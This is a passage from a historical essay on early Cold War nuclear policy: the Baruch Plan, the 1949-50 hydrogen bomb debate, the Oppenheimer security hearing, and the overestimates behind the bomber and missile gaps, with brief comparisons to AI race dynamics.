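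The Soviet position shifted that autumn. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned in October that his government appeared to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent international inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. The cables, which the Wilson Center published in 2020, show that Molotov was responding to American criticism. The concession was limited, because the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

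On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report that included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss 1946, New York Herald Tribune). (Zaidi and Dafoe wrongly place this vote in the Security Council.) The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block. Talks continued into 1948, but according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* the plan was dead by early 1947.

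### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. One was Stalin's determination to have a bomb. He started his crash programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so the plan's terms cannot have prompted it. Gromyko, one of Stalin's diplomats, said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have abandoned the project. Although this is a recollection, it fits what Stalin did.

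Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. There is good evidence for this too. The American army was shrinking rapidly, and many officials saw the bomb as the only thing that could stop a Soviet invasion of Europe. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that without an enforceable ban the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most". Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

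This reluctance came partly from underestimating the Soviet Union. Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. In 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He also believed that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the high-grade uranium. Officials who expected a twenty-year monopoly had little reason to trade it away, but it lasted only four years. Their underestimate contributed to a bad American decision about the race.

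Secrecy allowed the mistake to persist. Bush, Conant and Szilard all thought that the Soviets could find enough uranium and build a bomb fairly soon, but security rules stopped them from arguing the point openly. Groves could answer critics by saying that they did not know what he knew, and his uranium-buying programme was secret. Even military planners did not know how few bombs there were. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

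Moscow also had reason to see the plan as a way to lock in American advantage. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it for this reason, and infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition, and Baruch's speech supports this complaint about timing. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice, and the United States and its allies did have a majority at the UN. It is less clear that the unfairness decided the outcome, since Stalin might well have refused a fair plan, though a fairer offer would have tested whether he would.

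Even if both governments had been willing to agree, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet atomic plants were, and American planners badly lacked targets. The Soviets had reason to worry about this because, while only the United States had the bomb, several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also called for threatening the Soviet Union with war. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have told the Americans enough without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their state's existence.

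They therefore doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, and think it would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of equal strength. They also warn that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is poorly documented, so they put more weight on how officials reasoned than on the outcome. They think the AI supply chain looks harder to control than the nuclear one, with no obvious equivalent of an unauthorised uranium mine.

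### The atomic scientists' campaign

The scientists who had built the bomb helped the plan get as far as it did. In the autumn of 1945 they formed groups to campaign for international control, and about thirty of them went to Washington between October and December. They gave interviews and radio talks, wrote articles, and explained atomic energy to politicians who knew almost nothing about it. Oppenheimer brought many of the movement's ideas into the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and taught his fellow consultants the physics they needed.

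The scientists put much of their effort into a domestic fight over who would control atomic energy. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the army supported and which would have given the military a large role. Oppenheimer, Bush and Conant backed it, but most of the younger scientists opposed it and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the source of the reports. The news helped the military's case, and Truman stopped supporting civilian control for a time. But the scientists' side won in August, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with Lilienthal as its first chairman.

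Winning that victory took time and attention away from international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, judges that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into civilian control than into analysing their government's plans for the UN. Conservatives who sided with the military on the domestic bill also tended to side with it against international control.

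Baruch's appointment caught the scientists unprepared, and none of them was close enough to Truman to influence it. Truman had met Oppenheimer in October 1945 and afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist". The diplomat George Kennan found members of the scientists' movement "as innocent as six-year-old maidens" about politics. The scientists had been far more realistic than Groves about how long the American monopoly would last, but they could not get the public to act on their forecast. In September 1945, polls found that about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long.

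Scientists' support for international control weakened as relations with Moscow got worse and rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate the scientists at Oak Ridge. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer had given up too. He went to see Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks.

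## The hydrogen bomb decision and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949-1954

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American aircraft collected debris from the explosion a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. By the end of October his advisers were arguing in secret about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which scientists expected to be up to a thousand times as powerful. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield presents the German bomb as one of several races that Americans only imagined, but concedes that intelligence services sometimes underestimate a rival instead. American intelligence underestimated Soviet progress in 1949, when Soviet physicists were already studying the hydrogen bomb.

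The CIA had put the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb at mid-1953, and it repeated that estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the error largely to the belief, which Groves shared, that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year, and the only use for so much was producing uranium metal. Analysts calculated that the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But they trusted their figures for Soviet mines, which came from pre-war geological surveys, and so did not think the mines could supply that much.

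The atomic scientists' forecasts had been much closer. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes that the test still surprised most officials, many of whom had forgotten these forecasts or never heard them. These officials thought the United States had to respond to the test.

### The General Advisory Committee's report

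In a hydrogen bomb, the explosion of an atomic bomb makes the nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. American theorists had worked on the idea since the war without finding a design they knew would work. After the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five Atomic Energy Commissioners, revived it in a memorandum to his colleagues. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he wrote that he believed this memorandum had started the debate.

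The Commission turned to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the nine members, including Conant and the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight would endorse such an effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

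The committee considered the hydrogen bomb a different kind of weapon from the atomic bomb because its power had no inherent limit. Designers could make it larger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles, far more than any military target required, so using one would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. The committee was also unsure whether hydrogen bombs would do more damage per dollar than atomic bombs.

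Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building what might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have one within a decade. If the Soviets did build one, they argued, an American programme would not have deterred them, and the United States could do comparable damage in reply with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped an American example would help limit how total a war could become.

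Fermi and Rabi signed a separate annex that called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to say publicly that starting a programme would be wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the bomb. The pledge could begin without inspectors, the issue that had stalled talks on international control. Nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without test explosions, which other countries could probably detect, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs if someone cheated. The proposal relied on detecting tests, and the Air Force had just detected the Soviet atomic test within days, even though the CIA had misjudged the hidden programme behind it by four years.

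The committee still supported atomic weapons. It asked for more uranium and plutonium, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and continued work on "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient. York emphasises these requests because critics later accused Oppenheimer of opposing nuclear weapons in general.

### The case for building the bomb

The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build the hydrogen bomb since the early 1940s. In 1949 his allies included Strauss, the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, and Senator McMahon, whose bill for civilian control of atomic energy the atomic scientists had supported three years earlier. In York's summary, they argued that the Soviets were bound to build the bomb eventually, so if the United States held back, it would be choosing at best to become a second-class power and at worst to surrender.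 They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Strauss told Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to forgo the weapon on moral grounds.

On 23 November 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. This was their central disagreement with Oppenheimer's committee, which accepted that the Soviets might get the bomb first but thought American atomic bombs would still deter them from using it. The Chiefs considered coming second unacceptable however many atomic bombs the United States had.

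Neither side had good evidence about Soviet work on the weapon. Even in 1954 the physicist Hans Bethe, who had advised against a crash programme, thought it equally reasonable to believe that the Soviets had started by 1949 or that they had not. Bethe's editor later noted that they had. Teller and Strauss were right that the Soviets had started, but they had inferred this from their view of Stalin's government, much as Compton had assumed in 1942 that the Germans must be as far along as his own colleagues.

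Secrecy also kept participants from knowing how strong the US arsenal was. George Kennan, who was advising Secretary of State Acheson on the hydrogen bomb, never learned how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were, according to The New York Review of Books. Without that information, he could not properly judge the claim that existing bombs were enough. Truman insisted on keeping even the existence of the debate secret, and the public learned of it only after a senator mentioned it on television.

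### Truman's decision and NSC-68

Lilienthal and a majority of the Atomic Energy Commission sided with the scientists, but Truman did not. On 31 January 1950 he met Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson. By later accounts the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. He did not ask whether the Russians would build it if the United States offered not to, and his government never proposed Fermi and Rabi's pledge to Moscow.

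The *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), which Truman issued the same day, described the order as a decision to "continue" work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. Two days later, the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. His arrest strengthened the suspicion that the Soviets knew a great deal.

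Truman had also ordered a review of national strategy in light of Soviet atomic weapons. A group under Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as head of policy planning at the State Department, finished it in April as NSC-68, a secret paper for the National Security Council. NSC-68 said that "a new fanatic faith" drove the Soviet Union to seek control over the rest of the world. It estimated that the Soviets would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and might then be tempted to launch a surprise attack. It also said that whichever side got the hydrogen bomb first could put more pressure on the other. NSC-68 rejected both a preventive war and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied forces, conventional as well as nuclear. It argued that the Soviets would accept real limits only after the West had become much stronger.

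Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded South Korea in June. American military spending then roughly tripled.

NSC-68 was fairly accurate about Soviet weapons. According to *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012), the Soviet Union had about 200 nuclear weapons in 1955. NSC-68's claims about Soviet intentions had less support. The CIA office that had wrongly predicted when the Soviet Union would get the atomic bomb had also consistently reported that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury writes that later research has vindicated this judgement. The CIA abolished the office in late 1950, largely because of its error about the bomb.

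### The tests and the Soviet programme

The American programme made little progress until March 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way for a small atomic explosion to ignite an arbitrarily large amount of fusion fuel. The idea changed Oppenheimer's mind. He later testified that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they do it first and argue about its use afterwards. He also said he could not imagine the committee writing its report in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951. His opposition had therefore rested partly on doubts about the design.

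The main tests followed over the next few years. For comparison, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, or 0.015 megatons.

| Date | Country and test | Yield | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States, Mike | 10 megatons | First Teller-Ulam device; weighed over 50 tons |
| November 1952 | United States, King | 0.5 megatons | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union, "Joe 4" | 0.4 megatons | Partly fusion; an aircraft could carry it |
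| 1 March 1954 | United States, Bravo | 15 megatons | Teller-Ulam design suitable for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, RDS-37 | About 1.6 megatons | Similar to Teller-Ulam; dropped from an aircraft |

The Soviet test of August 1953 shocked Washington because it came only nine months after Mike. But York points out that the bomb was less powerful than the largest American fission bomb, and that its designers could not scale it up to many megatons. The Soviets took three years after Mike to test a true equivalent.

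Soviet records show that each side was responding to the other. German Goncharov, who worked on the 1955 bomb, writes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) that Soviet physicists began studying the hydrogen bomb in 1945 because of intelligence reports about American research. In March 1948 Fuchs gave a Soviet agent a detailed account of an American design, which Stalin and his colleagues took as evidence that the United States might be close to a major advance. That June they ordered a study of whether such a bomb was possible. The American research had a low priority and the design would not have worked, so Soviet leaders were also racing against a rival whose progress they overestimated.

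Andrei Sakharov joined the study that summer and within months proposed the layered design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. But Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear project, put off new decisions until the day Truman announced his decision. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996), a Soviet committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered its scientists to build it.

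The American tests helped the Soviets develop their own hydrogen bomb. After Mike, Beria demanded every possible effort. Soviet physicists concluded from Bravo that the Americans had found a much better design, and within about two months they had worked out for themselves the central idea of using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Fuchs had given them a version of that idea in 1948, but nobody had recognised its value.

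### Whether waiting would have been safe

York assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. In the case he considers most probable, the Soviets would still have tested their layered bomb in August 1953, and the United States would have detected it and started a crash programme. With better computers and the results of its work on boosted bombs, the United States would have tested a large hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. Without evidence from the Mike test that a better design existed, the Soviets would not have tested theirs until 1957 or 1958.

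In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested their hydrogen bomb in November 1955, at about the same time as the Americans. York thinks a few months either way would not have mattered, because a country needs several years to turn a prototype into an arsenal. Wellerstein is largely persuaded, and adds that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200, and bases much closer to its rival. But he asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash programme. Bethe thought the discovery was largely accidental. Teller told the 1954 hearing that it had not been particularly difficult and that, with enough effort, the Americans might have had the hydrogen bomb in 1947.

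Sakharov, who had by then won the Nobel Peace Prize as a human rights campaigner, defended Teller in 1989. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, quotes his view that Stalin and Beria would never have given up the weapon. Sakharov thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and in both cases would have hurried to exploit it. Gorelik agrees that Teller understood the Soviet leadership better than most of his colleagues did. There had been no American offer, so Sakharov could not have seen how Stalin would respond to one, but he knew the Soviet programme from the inside, and Stalin's conduct over international control supports his view.

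The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because York already assumes that Stalin would have gone ahead. In the game, a state got 0 if it held back while its rival raced, and 1 if both raced. York in effect raises the 0 to nearly 1, because atomic bombs would still have protected the United States if it had started late. If the figure is exactly 1, holding back is worth 4 − 3*p* and racing 3 − 2*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival races. Holding back is then better by 1 − *p*, so it is never the worse choice. But if starting late lowers that figure by even half a point, holding back is better only when *p* is below two-thirds, and Sakharov put *p* close to 1.

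The evidence about that danger favours York. Even in his worst case, the Soviet Union would not have had a multi-megaton bomb until more than two years after Stalin's death in March 1953, and it would have faced a far larger American arsenal. However, York's comparison of arsenals does not rule out the possibility that a Soviet lead of some months would have frightened American allies or encouraged Khrushchev to take risks.

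The benefit to the United States of waiting is less certain. York thought Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms limits than Truman and Stalin, might have agreed to forgo the hydrogen bomb, but he put the chance at much less than even. He thought the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk. Goncharov's chronology, which York did not have in 1975, makes a delay in the Soviet programme more plausible, but it cannot show that either government would have used the time to negotiate.

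### The Oppenheimer hearing

*We Knew That If We Succeeded*, in Invention & Technology, reports that many people in Congress and the Air Force considered the 1949 advice treasonous. William Borden, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb as McMahon's chief aide, wrote to the FBI in November 1953 that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss now chaired, began proceedings to revoke his security clearance.

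Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives. A more serious one concerned a lie he had told a security officer in 1943 about a friend's suggestion that scientists might pass information to the Soviet Union. But the Commission also charged him with opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, and it used advice the government had requested from him in confidence as evidence.

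A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Vannevar Bush told its members that no board should use the strong opinions a man had expressed to decide whether he could serve his country. Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer to be loyal, but that if the question was one of wisdom and judgement since 1945, "one would be wiser not to grant clearance". Teller was thus treating what he considered poor judgement about a weapon as a reason to deem someone a security risk.

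The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, yet voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing" and faulted him for not supporting the programme enthusiastically. On 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the Commission upheld the decision by four to one. It dropped the hydrogen bomb argument and cited his associations and defects of character instead.

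The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Gorelik quotes, defended the outcome as fair because an unknown person who had told the same lie would certainly have lost clearance. But the government had known about the lie for years and had cleared Oppenheimer again in 1947. It acted only after his advice had made him powerful enemies, one of whom now ran the Commission.

The hearing removed the government's most influential scientific adviser, and many physicists shunned Teller for the rest of his life. Scientists in government continued to dissent. Rabi, Bethe and York all served on the Science Advisory Committee that Eisenhower set up in 1957, and supported a ban on nuclear tests. The hearing's effect on less eminent advisers is harder to measure, since they had little reason to record advice they decided not to give. They had seen that an adviser could lose his career over a recommendation he had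 made five years earlier, even after a board had found him loyal.

On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's responsibilities, annulled the 1954 decision. She concluded that the Commission had broken its own rules and treated Oppenheimer unfairly. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and the Commission had denied those lawyers documents that its own counsel could use. Granholm did not decide whether Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967, should have kept his clearance.

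## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955-1961

Western observers saw a new Soviet jet bomber at the May Day parade in Moscow in 1954, while the board in Washington was still hearing Oppenheimer's case. They called it the Bison, and it seemed comparable to the American B-52, which could carry hydrogen bombs to another continent. Over the next seven years, American intelligence agencies first forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of bombers able to reach the United States, and later that it would soon have hundreds of missiles that could do so. The Soviet Union never had more than about 150 of the bombers, and in 1961 it had four launchers for the missiles.

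The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers for the president and senior officials. The CIA drafted the estimates from contributions by all the intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagreed could record its dissent (Steury, 1996, *Intentions and Capabilities*). In the 1950s the CIA largely left analysis of each branch of the Soviet armed forces to its American counterpart, so the Air Force supplied the projections of Soviet bombers.

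### From ten bombers to seven hundred

At an air display in Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force flew ten Bison heavy bombers, probably all it had, past the reviewing stand twice, in a different formation the second time. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history, observers thought they had seen at least 20 aircraft. Analysts then assumed the Soviets had up to 40, because some of any bomber fleet is always under repair. That July the Soviets also showed three Bears, another type of heavy bomber, which appeared to be in regular production.

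In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons, and they forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. Nothing seen in Moscow could support the forecast, so the analysts had to guess how many bombers Soviet leaders would want. They reasoned that these leaders would feel obliged to prepare an attack on American nuclear forces and would have to rely on bombers until they had missiles. The analysts admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the Soviet bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us", but the table below that statement gave a single figure for each type of aircraft.

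Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* says the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers. The forecasts for refuelling tankers were even less accurate. In 1954 the agencies expected 850 by 1959, although the Soviet air force had never refuelled a plane in flight, and it acquired about 70. Garthoff thinks American analysts were projecting their own priorities onto Soviet planners, who worried more about American bases in Europe and Asia. They therefore expected too few of the medium bombers that could attack those bases. The analysts forecast about 700 by 1958, and by 1960 the Soviet Union had more than twice as many.

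In 1956 the United States began flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over Soviet territory. CIA analysts used its photographs to study aircraft factories. By 1958 they could identify only one factory making Bison bombers, and its output had peaked at three or four a month the previous summer. They cut their estimate of heavy bombers in service to between 100 and 125.

The United States had meanwhile built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. *Are you really in a race?* presents this as a response to the mistaken estimates, but many were B-47 medium bombers, which the Air Force had begun to deploy in 1953, before the scare. The effect on the B-52 was clearer. The Air Force used the scare to press for faster B-52 production, and eventually bought almost 750.

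The alarm continued after the 1958 correction because analysts had to explain why the Soviet Union had stopped building heavy bombers. One reason they gave was that Soviet leaders were increasingly confident of having intercontinental missiles early. The analysts were right that Soviet leaders preferred missiles, but their explanation made the shortage of bombers another reason to expect a large missile force.

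### Sputnik, the Gaither Report and Khrushchev's bluff

In March 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which turned out to be about right. The American Atlas missile failed its first test in June. In August the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", the agencies moved their estimate up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They added that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after that and 500 within two or three years.

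In a footnote to their August 1958 estimate, the analysts explained that they had "selected arbitrarily" those figures of 100 and 500 to give some idea of how fast Soviet industry could build and deploy missiles, not to estimate how many the Soviet Union wanted or would have. But the estimate gave no other number to readers who wanted to know how many missiles to expect. Even Garthoff, writing decades later with access to the footnotes, treats the 500 as a failed forecast when he compares it with the true figure of four.

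On 7 November 1957, a panel that Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence gave him a secret report, usually called the Gaither Report after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, helped write it. The panel warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it recommended building many more American missiles and a national system of fallout shelters. Someone leaked the conclusions, and *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise* recounts that the Washington Post ran the story in December under the headline "Secret report sees U.S. in grave peril". Readers learned that experts with access to secrets were frightened, but they could not see how thin the evidence was.

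Khrushchev encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ballistic missiles, and in November that a single factory had produced more than 250 in a year. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the West, reported in 1961 that these claims were a bluff meant to make Western governments plan as if Soviet power were already enormous.

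The first Soviet ICBM, which Western analysts called the SS-6, was about twice the size of its American counterparts, and its supercooled fuel could not be stored in the missile. It worked well in tests but was so awkward to handle that the Soviet Union deployed only four launchers and turned to developing a replacement.

John F. Kennedy, then a senator, took up the missile gap in a speech in August 1958 and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. He accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not publish the U-2 photographs that supported him. In January 1961, after Kennedy had won the election, Eisenhower used his last State of the Union message to call the bomber gap a fiction and say that the missile gap looked like another.

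### The agencies' rival forecasts

By the time of the campaign, the official figures had fallen far below 500. In February 1960 all the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, and most saw no sign of a crash programme. They still disagreed widely about the next few years, as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show. The figures below are for missiles on launchers.

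| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in later years |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140-200; Air Force 185 | Mid-1963: 350-450; Air Force 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA 150; Army and Navy 50; Air Force 200 | Mid-1963: CIA 400; Army and Navy 200; Air Force 700 |
| June 1961 | 50-100 | Mid-1964: up to 400 |
| September 1961 | 10-25; Air Force about 50 | Mid-1963: 75-125; Air Force about 250 |
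| Actual number | 4 | Levelled off at 209 in 1963-65 |

The Army and Navy forecasts came closest. Their August 1960 forecast for summer 1961 was still more than ten times too high, but their forecast of 200 for mid-1963 was close to the level at which Soviet deployment settled.

The agencies were mostly reading the same evidence. They had reviewed all of it again before the August 1960 estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. Apart from the known test range, they had found no launch site that anyone could positively identify as operational, and no sign of troops training to use ICBMs. The majority thought this was too little direct evidence to determine the size of the programme, so they looked for clues in Soviet strategy and industrial capacity. The head of Army intelligence objected that much of the evidence the majority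 considered insufficient pointed to a small force, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

A long pause in Soviet ICBM testing in 1958 and 1959 led to a similar dispute. Air Force intelligence took the pause to mean that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was deploying it quickly. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought the missile had problems.

The Air Force also had a darker view of Soviet aims. Most of the other agencies believed Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if they thought one was coming. Air Force intelligence believed they wanted enough superiority to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it. In September 1961 the Air Force listed the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" as evidence of a substantial ICBM force that nobody had found.

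The services also had money at stake. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more of them. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds. These interests may have influenced both sides, but they do not show that either was lying.

One check on the services' figures did work. In January 1960 Khrushchev said the Soviet armed forces had about 3.6 million men, when the American estimate was over 4.3 million. CIA director Allen Dulles ordered a new study, and his analysts pressed the services to justify their numbers in detail, which they often could not do. By May all the agencies had accepted that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct", even though he was bluffing about missiles at the time.

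### Ellsberg at RAND

Daniel Ellsberg first worked at RAND, a California research institute with close ties to the Air Force, in the summer of 1958. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), which Belfield's essay draws on, Ellsberg recalled that secret predictions of Soviet missile strength were then at their highest, with several hundred ICBMs expected by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade.

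RAND's analysts worried less about the number of Soviet weapons than about what those weapons could do in a surprise attack. If Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on their runways, the United States could not retaliate. Soviet leaders could then start a war they expected to survive, or use the threat of one to force concessions. Almost everyone at RAND was working to prevent this.

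Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks that summer, reading secret studies late into the night. He and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, were in their late twenties and did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Ellsberg felt that he and his colleagues knew more about the danger than the generals, Congress or even the president, and he called this knowledge "an enlivening burden".

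These analysts enjoyed disagreeing with one another. When Ellsberg gave an opinion at his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was "absolutely wrong", and Ellsberg was delighted to have found people who argued so bluntly. But in his account they argued about how to meet the threat, and virtually all of the secret studies he read took the Soviet build-up as given. The analysts could not correct that assumption by reasoning well, and security rules kept most outsiders from challenging it. Ellsberg wrote this almost sixty years later, as a famous opponent of nuclear weapons, so he may have made the atmosphere seem more uniform than it was.

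### How the gap closed

The United States came close to settling the question on May 1, 1960, when Francis Gary Powers flew a U-2 over the Soviet Union. His targets included a suspected missile base at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, which was then the country's only operational ICBM site. Soviet forces shot him down before he reached it, and the overflights ended.

The first American photographic satellites, code-named Corona, began to provide useful coverage over the winter of 1960-61. Kennedy's secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, examined the evidence soon after taking office and told reporters informally that he had found no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in a WGBH interview that the remark was "a sort of 3-day wonder" and embarrassed the White House. In March McNamara was pressing for a review of all the evidence on Soviet missiles,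 according to a memorandum in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NIE 11-8-61* (1961).

Ellsberg remembered the finding as "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs at Plesetsk. Belfield dates that finding to the estimate of 7 June 1961, but the June estimate gave 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies lowered the figure to between 10 and 25 only in September, when they had new satellite photographs. The September estimate is reproduced in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

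The low figure allowed for a few launchers at the test range and one operational base, perhaps Plesetsk. The high figure allowed for bases the satellites had missed, because the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas. They thought Plesetsk might have only two launchers, but possibly four or more. Later CIA histories put the number of operational launchers at four. Ellsberg was therefore right about what the Soviet Union had, but nobody in Washington could have known the exact number in 1961.

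Ellsberg concluded that the new estimate undermined the studies he had worked on and also "virtually demolished" the premise that Soviet leaders were pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. By his reckoning, 1959 to 1962 was the Soviet Union's only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and it had not tried.

The administration made the correction public on 21 October 1961, in a speech Gilpatric gave to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. According to excerpts in Time, he said that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit in a first strike. He mentioned 600 heavy bombers. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said the speech had to do with both the crisis over Berlin, where Khrushchev was threatening Western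 access, and discussions with the NATO allies.

Belfield, following Ellsberg, argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier. He also describes the Soviet test of 30 October, the largest nuclear explosion in history, as part of the immediate response. But Khrushchev had announced that test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke.

### The American build-up and the Soviet response

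Gilpatric announced in the same speech that the United States was speeding up delivery of its Polaris submarines and enlarging production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that could be kept ready to fire in an underground silo. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titan missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. The Air Force had wanted far more. Gresham reports that General Thomas Power, who commanded its bombers and ICBMs, pressed for 10,000 Minutemen.

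The decision to expand these programmes came in early 1961, before the agencies had corrected their estimates, and by the autumn factories, contracts and military plans depended on it. Gilpatric defended the expansion by pointing to likely improvements in Soviet weapons. The journalist David Halberstam later reported that when White House advisers argued that about half as many missiles would do, McNamara agreed but said he could not ask Congress for fewer. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that the United States would not have built such a large force if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

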